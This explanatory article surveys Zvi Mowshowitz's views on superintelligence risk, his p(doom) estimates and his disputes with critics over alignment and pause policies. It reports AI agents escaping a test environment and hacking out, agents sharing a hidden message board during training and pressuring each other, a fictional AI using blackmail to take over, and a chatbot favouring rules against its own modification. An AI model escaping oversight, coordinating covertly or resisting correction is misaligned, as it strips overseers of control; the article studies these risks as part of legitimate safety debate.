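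In August 2026, Mowshowitz discussed the attack on one of those companies, Hugging Face, on The Cognitive Revolution. He was surprised that nobody had made sure the test environment was cut off from the internet, and that nobody then looked at it for a week, but not that an AI had hacked its way out. He was more concerned that the agents tried than about how far they got. The incident makes it easier to believe that copies of an AI would cooperate and that humans would fail to pay attention. But those agents were far from superintelligent, and the incident provides little evidence about whether one AI could outrun all the others.

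### Giving control away

Mowshowitz thinks AIs could gain power in a much duller way than the story describes. He writes that people will probably hand them control with almost no safeguards, and notes that Albania has already appointed an AI minister. By his account, the story has Sable fight for power at every step to show that it would win even then. He adds that many people who know little about AI would otherwise object that humans could never be so careless.

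In the September 2025 interview he described a version in which every AI does what its owner asks. Some owners tell their agents to pursue resources as hard as possible. Those agents gain more and more of the resources, and everyone else loses out.

Mowshowitz does not think solving alignment would be enough. In August 2026, he said that a 95% chance of alignment would mean at least a 5% chance of doom, not exactly 5%. Suppose misaligned superintelligence is always fatal, and humans are also outcompeted in a fifth of the cases where alignment works. The total risk would be 5% plus a fifth of 95%, or 24%. The one-fifth is made up, but any figure above zero pushes the total above 5%.

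He had told a story like this in *AI #1*. A search engine much like Sydney treats people better if they praise it, so people and then organisations start flattering it. The flattery grows into a social movement, the chatbot's output favours rules against modifying it, and humans eventually lose control of the future to a text predictor with no goals. At the time he put little probability on that "or anything remotely like it", and said it was not the real risk. In 2025 he wrote that humans would "likely default" to giving up control of their own accord. The later statement was about far more capable systems, so the two are compatible, but the idea has clearly become more important in his thinking.

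### Compared with the 2023 list

Mowshowitz had already made most of the argument in *AI #1*, in a list of 21 basic points. The table shows where the list and the review overlap.

| Subject | February 2023 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Any AGI design can have any end goal | The same |
| The default result | AGI kills everyone | Superintelligence probably kills everyone |
| Understanding LLMs | Nobody understands them or can properly control them | Researchers have made a little progress |
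| Hitting the alignment target | The target has "measure zero" | No known method works, but someone might find one |
| Stopping an unaligned superintelligence | "Zero chance" | It would win |
| Failing at the first attempt | Everyone dies | The same |
| Racing to build it first | Most people who justify this, and likely all, are fooling themselves | It could be the least bad option left |

The 2023 wording is more absolute, but some of it is weaker than it seems. In mathematics, a random choice has no chance of landing in a set of measure zero. Mowshowitz compared alignment to landing a rocket on the moon, which will certainly fail if nobody knows how to aim. That leaves open whether someone could learn to aim, and the same list mentions a few people whose plans "could possibly work". The "zero chance" applies only to a superintelligence that already exists and is acting against human interests.

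He used the moon rocket analogy again in the September 2025 interview, adding that a rocket that can correct its own course does not need perfect aim at launch. Similarly, developers might build an AI that wants to become more virtuous and helps them find the right target. He warned that he is not a machine learning expert, that listeners should not trust his specific ideas, and that he did not want to give false hope.

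Mowshowitz does not appear to have said that he is less worried than he was in 2023, and his softer tone in the review is not enough to show that he is. He wrote the list in a hurry as a primer, and in the review he was explaining how he differed from two people who are more certain of doom than he is.

### His numbers

Mowshowitz's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, known in the field as "p(doom)", has risen slightly. He put it at 60% in an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Theo Jaffee. By his September 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, it was 70%. When the host asked whether it had fallen, he said it had risen a little, though not enough to reach 80%. He considered longer timelines good news, but thought they were outweighed by American policy on selling chips to China and the effects of reinforcement learning. The rise from 60% to 70% may not mean much, because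 he gives only one significant figure.

His estimate is far above the median of 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95%.

The "probably" in the review assumes that someone builds a superintelligence. In the interview, he did not say whether his 70% depends on the same assumption, so it isn't clear how the two relate. If the 70% is an overall probability, and there is a 90% chance that someone builds a superintelligence, his probability of doom given superintelligence would be about 78%.

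The 70% seems to be his latest published number, but he still describes the danger in words. In August 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that with "even moderate prudence" things would probably go extraordinarily well. Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought even good odds would require much more than moderate prudence, and that without nearly unprecedented cooperation between countries, people could do everything basically right and still face large odds of disaster.

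Mowshowitz sounded more cheerful in his Thanksgiving update of 26 November, writing that he was increasingly thankful that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed", and that more people were joining the effort to get everyone through alive. He gave no new probability, and someone who puts the chance of doom at 70% can say without contradiction that it is not settled. Later in the update, he asked how people could build superintelligence without handing power over to it. If they can't, or can only do so by doing something even worse, he wrote, perhaps they should not build it.

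## Where he and his critics disagree

Mowshowitz's "probably" puts him between Yudkowsky and Soares on one side and most of their critics on the other. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (Mowshowitz), he reports that Yudkowsky and Soares give humanity a 0.5% to 2% chance of surviving superintelligence. He finds that much confidence extreme, but thinks a 98% chance of extinction is "a lot less absurd than 2%". Many of the critics also put the risk well above 2%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks rogue AI is a real possibility and that nobody has solved alignment. Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* says she seriously worries about superintelligence. The critics mostly dispute how likely the disaster is and what it would justify doing.

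### Would training leave room for humans?

John Pressman, who writes about AI, accepts most of the individual statements in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but thinks alignment is much easier than the book claims. Mowshowitz writes in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Pressman believes researchers have "solved the human values loading problem", the problem of getting human values into an AI at all.

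In *More Was Possible*, her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier points out that the most capable AI systems learn from text that people wrote, which carries human values and ways of thinking. When these systems have harmed people, the reasons have been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter users, for example, because flattery keeps people engaged and makes money. The book presents Sydney as an example of an alien mind, but Collier thinks it behaved much like a jealous ex-girlfriend. Developers have since made such open hostility rare. Collier agrees that the techniques they used might fail on far more capable systems, but she objects that the book never mentions them.

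Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, object more broadly that the book lacks evidence.

Mowshowitz thinks Pressman greatly overstates his case but has an important point. For related reasons, Mowshowitz's estimate of how hard alignment will be is lower than the book's. He doesn't think this changes the conclusion much, since Pressman also expects developers to fail badly on their present course.

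He says "probably" in large part because of an idea from Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies how LLMs behave. As Mowshowitz understands the idea, developers would need to make an AI that wants to do what they should have meant, rather than specify the right goal exactly. They might do this with a much better version of whatever Anthropic did with an older model, Claude Opus 3. Such an AI would help correct their mistakes. He is not optimistic that this would work, or that anyone would carry it out well, but he prefers it to every other technical plan he has seen and can imagine it succeeding.

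Other critics accept that an AI's goals might be somewhat wrong but doubt that this would be fatal. The philosopher Will MacAskill seems to think that a risk-averse AI might settle for something like a salary instead of gambling on a takeover. Mowshowitz calls that a pitiful deal for the AI and asks whether humans are risk-averse.

A reader of his post objected that AIs run on chips that wear out, and that replacing them takes a worldwide supply chain and the knowledge of tens of millions of people. The reader argued that it would be insane for an AI to kill those people, although it might well take control of them. According to the book, a superintelligence could build machines to do their jobs. If so, AI's dependence on human workers would protect people only temporarily.

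Robin Hanson also thinks humans might have a long period in which to reward AIs for good behaviour and respond to bad behaviour. Mowshowitz expects that influence to fade quickly once AI is sufficiently superhuman. They also disagree about what would count as a good outcome, which no experiment could settle. Hanson suspects that joy is common among possible minds, so a future without humans could still contain plenty of it. Mowshowitz can imagine futures he would consider worthless even though they were full of happy minds.

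Experiments could help resolve the rest of the disagreement. If models stayed honest as they became more capable, and as developers trained them harder on results, that would support Pressman's view. But Mowshowitz expects a clever enough AI to hide its bad behaviour, so good behaviour alone would not convince him. His position is therefore hard to refute by watching what models do, so the complaint about evidence has some force on this point. A reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings would give either side much better evidence.

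### Do all the steps have to succeed?

Marcus thinks the story of Sable, the book's fictional rogue AI, depends on too many unlikely events. In the story, AIs decide to build biological weapons and blackmail everyone in their way, everyone gives in, and the authorities notice nothing. He writes that if you multiply the chances together, "you wind up with really long odds".

Mowshowitz replies that the danger does not depend on the AI succeeding at every step. He describes an AI that tries different actions, keeps backup plans and expects many moves to fail. Any one story has to include many specific events, but the AI could win in other ways.

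Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Every step or route in the table has a 50% chance of working.

| Invented case | Chance that the AI wins |
|---|---|
| Five steps, all of them necessary | 3% |
| Five independent routes, any one of them enough | 97% |
| Five routes that all work or all fail together | 50% |
| Three necessary steps, with five independent routes through each | 91% |
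| The same, but one of the three steps has only one route | 47% |

The first figure is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%. The second is the chance that at least one of the five routes succeeds, which is 1 minus that 3%.

Marcus's argument works only if every step is necessary and remains uncertain even after the earlier ones have succeeded. Mowshowitz's works only if there are many routes that wouldn't all fail for the same reason. The last row is probably the most realistic challenge to him, because a single bottleneck limits the total however many options the AI has elsewhere. Mowshowitz also argues that human safeguards would tend to fail together, but the AI's plans might too, if one failed attempt led people to switch off the computers it runs on.

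Marcus expects people to fight back. He quotes the Prussian general Moltke's remark that no plan survives contact with the enemy, and considers an AI victory possible but not inevitable. Mowshowitz is very confident that Marcus is wrong. He doesn't believe anyone would turn off all the server farms at the first sign of trouble, and adds that a superintelligence would choose its moves by predicting how people would react. But he thinks they need not agree on this, because Marcus accepts that such an AI would have a large chance of winning, and Mowshowitz considers that reason enough not to build it.

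How people respond to partial failures is some evidence in this disagreement. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026) that OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, and that the company found out only after the attack on Hugging Face. This supports his low opinion of human vigilance. But OpenAI did find out, and then deliberately slowed its development. An AI trying to take over would have had to prevent that response or survive it.

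### Will conditions change first?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects important changes before anyone builds superintelligence, and thinks they could affect whether building it would probably kill everyone. But he considers the first two parts of the book the best explanation of the basic risk for a general audience. Mowshowitz could not find where Shlegeris says what the changes would be. He points out that the book also treats such changes as possible, but not as likely to happen soon or by default.

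Collier thinks the authors have ignored large changes in AI that have already happened. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's rules by hand, and concluded that its values would go badly wrong as it improved itself. The book argues that AI will have alien values because developers grow it and cannot write the values in. Collier finds it suspicious that such different technology led to the same conclusion, and calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence".

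Collier mainly criticizes the idea of fast takeoff, a sudden leap from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has spent years there. Collier argues that if progress is continuous, developers will have "more than one shot at the goal", because what they learn from one system will help with the next. Yudkowsky told her that his argument does not depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, and complains that the idea gets only two sentences in the book's introduction.

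Mowshowitz was disappointed by her review because he thought she was arguing against an imaginary position. In the story, humans have already lost control before Sable rapidly improves itself. He also thinks the argument doesn't need a single dominant AI, and that several competing ones would be more dangerous, since developers in a close race have less time for safety. He adds that even continuous progress has been very fast and could still turn into an intelligence explosion later.

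Both sides have a point. Even if progress is gradual, there is still a step from the last AI that humans could stop to the first that they could not, and a mistake after that step is permanent. But gradual progress does let developers study systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous one. The underlying disagreement is about how much developers can learn from those systems.

Jeffrey Ladish defended the authors against much of Collier's review but agreed with her about the village idiot and Einstein. He thought AIs that are not yet strongly superhuman might help with alignment research. Mowshowitz calls the extra time "a major source of hope", though he expects it to last years rather than decades, and thinks this is a good point for critics to press.

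Under that post, a reader complained that Mowshowitz kept listing things the argument does not rely on, and asked what it does rely on. The closest thing to an answer is a short restatement of the argument in his reply to Marcus. The restatement does not mention fast takeoff, but it assumes an AI that pursues its goal to the limit, and Pressman and MacAskill disagree with that assumption.

Nostream, a pseudonymous blogger, puts the risk at 10% to 20%. By Mowshowitz's account, Nostream argues that accepting any one of several objections to the book should lower a reader's estimate that far. Mowshowitz thinks this treats the danger as a single chain, so that breaking any link makes the world mostly safe. He also thinks Nostream reads too much into the good behaviour of current LLMs. But he praises Nostream's post for its specific arguments. He says that even if he held Nostream's view, he would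 want to delay building superintelligence for a while if that were possible.

By December 2026, OpenAI had agreed to let in outside evaluators, at least in some form, and the head of Anthropic was calling for slower progress. Shlegeris might have hoped for changes like these. But OpenAI's agents escaped that same year. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe them debating, pressuring each other and choosing leaders. That sounds quite human, as Collier would expect, but it did not make the agents safe.

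### What should be done?

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on developing more powerful AI. An international authority would monitor all the computing power that could train or run it. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI techniques. If a country outside the treaty started building a data centre for advanced AI, the members would ask it to stop and offer it membership on equal terms. If it refused, they would destroy the data centre by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional airstrike, even under threat of nuclear retaliation.

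Collier notes that the largest training runs already use tens of thousands of chips. She reports that mainstream AI safety organisations consider these policies impossible to implement and ruinous for the world economy.

Mowshowitz does not endorse the ban, because he is not convinced that it is the only way to survive. The nine-chip limit struck him as insane at first, but he regards it as negotiable. He believes governments could monitor whatever hardware they chose to, although he does not know what they would do about consumer chips in the long run. In his review he called for governments to prepare by learning more about AI, requiring companies to disclose more, and working out now how to agree on a treaty and enforce it, in case they need one.

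At the time he thought it was "certainly true" that a unilateral pause would not help. He thought the best outcome would be for everyone to agree not to build superintelligence until they were in a much better position to do so.

He also said that to change his mind about building it, someone would have to show either that the problem lacks the features that make it so deadly or that developers have methods that make them very likely to succeed. By that standard, showing that doom is less than certain is not enough. If he ever came to support going ahead, he would expect the reason to be a new approach to alignment.

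#### Small measures or a treaty

Mowshowitz disagrees with the authors about more modest policies. One critic, Nomads Vagabonds, argued that anyone who sincerely expects an apocalypse should propose policies politicians might accept, since even a 1% reduction in risk is worth having. Mowshowitz replied that this makes sense only if the modest measures work. The authors think such measures would achieve very little, so they ask for what they believe is necessary. Mowshowitz thinks smaller changes can matter more than the authors believe, and advises people who agree with him to pursue them while saying they would support the larger demand.

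Different starting estimates of the chance of survival could explain much of this difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that campaigners can either push for modest rules that raise the chance of survival by a third, or spend the same effort on a 5% chance of a treaty that makes survival certain. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 1% would expect to gain about 0.3 percentage points from the rules and 5 from the treaty campaign. Someone who puts it at 30% would expect to gain 10 from the rules and 3.5 from the campaign. Given their estimates, it is reasonable for the first person to favor the treaty campaign and the second to favor the rules.

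#### What if alignment works?

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen recommended the book but saw significant holes in its central argument. His main objection, as Mowshowitz reports it, was that even a superintelligence that obeys its owners would be destabilising at best and fatal at worst, a problem for which Nielsen had no good solution. Mowshowitz worries about this a lot, but thinks the book's authors would consider it a good problem to have.

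More than a year later, Mowshowitz does not seem to have one either. He opposes handing the future over to AI, but in December 2026 he acknowledged that every known alternative looks even worse in some way. This gives him a reason for caution even if Pressman is right to be optimistic about alignment.

#### Stopping alone

His view of unilateral pauses began to change in the summer of 2026. Employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for a way to slow AI development later if necessary. News about OpenAI's escaped agents followed. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that it was no longer rational for anyone at a leading company to work on making AI more capable, and that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz did not agree yet, but was "a lot less confident about this" than he had been two weeks earlier.

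Mowshowitz still thought a full pause was unwarranted but warned that this could change quickly. Of the intermediate options, he was most interested in requiring safety cases, in which a developer must make a reasoned argument that its system is safe. He also liked reserving a minimum share of computing power for alignment and safety, though he saw obvious problems in defining what would count. Senator Bernie Sanders went further that month and asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause at once, quoting their past promises to stop if the danger became too great.

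In November the argument turned to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), a term Scott Alexander coined for a position he opposes. Under SURA, companies and countries that take alignment seriously should stop even if others keep racing, and worried employees should quit. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz (2026) called this the big debate of the week.

Alexander compares two broad plans. Plan A is a global pause, which he supports but thinks will probably not happen. Plan C covers everything else and relies on the more careful companies leading when it matters. He thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives come from Plan C, and that SURA would ruin it by taking those companies out of the race.

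Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that the world needs a fallback and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he isn't sure. He thinks SURA obviously works when people quit and raise the alarm, and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He is very uncertain whether alignment under Plan C would be nearly hopeless or difficult but very doable.

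Others also criticized Alexander. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says a better pause would be conditional, with a company stopping its capability research, moving the staff to alignment and products, and resuming if nobody followed. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says Plan C amounts in practice to the old argument that the good side must build the dangerous thing first. Alexander replied, in a passage Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment.

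The two sides want much the same thing but disagree about what to do if they can't get it. The most useful evidence would be how rival companies responded after one of them stopped. Irving's conditional pause would provide some of that evidence, but the company that paused would lose part of its lead.

#### Amodei's proposals

Plan C depends on companies like Anthropic. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, although progress would "still seem fast". In a second essay in November, he proposed a law whose main elements are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a way to pace development as a whole.

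In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects most to the introduction of Amodei's essay, which says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that competence and moderate caution deal with most of the problems of today's systems, but he does not expect them to be enough for superintelligence.

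He also criticises Anthropic's "race to the top", the strategy of adopting good practices and pressing competitors to copy them. Amodei says that job candidates who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice often get other companies interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this, but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too. He adds that a company in second place could set a good example just as well, and that Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate".

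Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei that federal rules should not stop states from regulating the most advanced AI more strictly. He would let federal rules override state law on more ordinary matters, such as deepfakes and content labels. Both think companies should remain liable for the harm they cause but that liability alone is not enough, in Mowshowitz's view because the incentives are misaligned.
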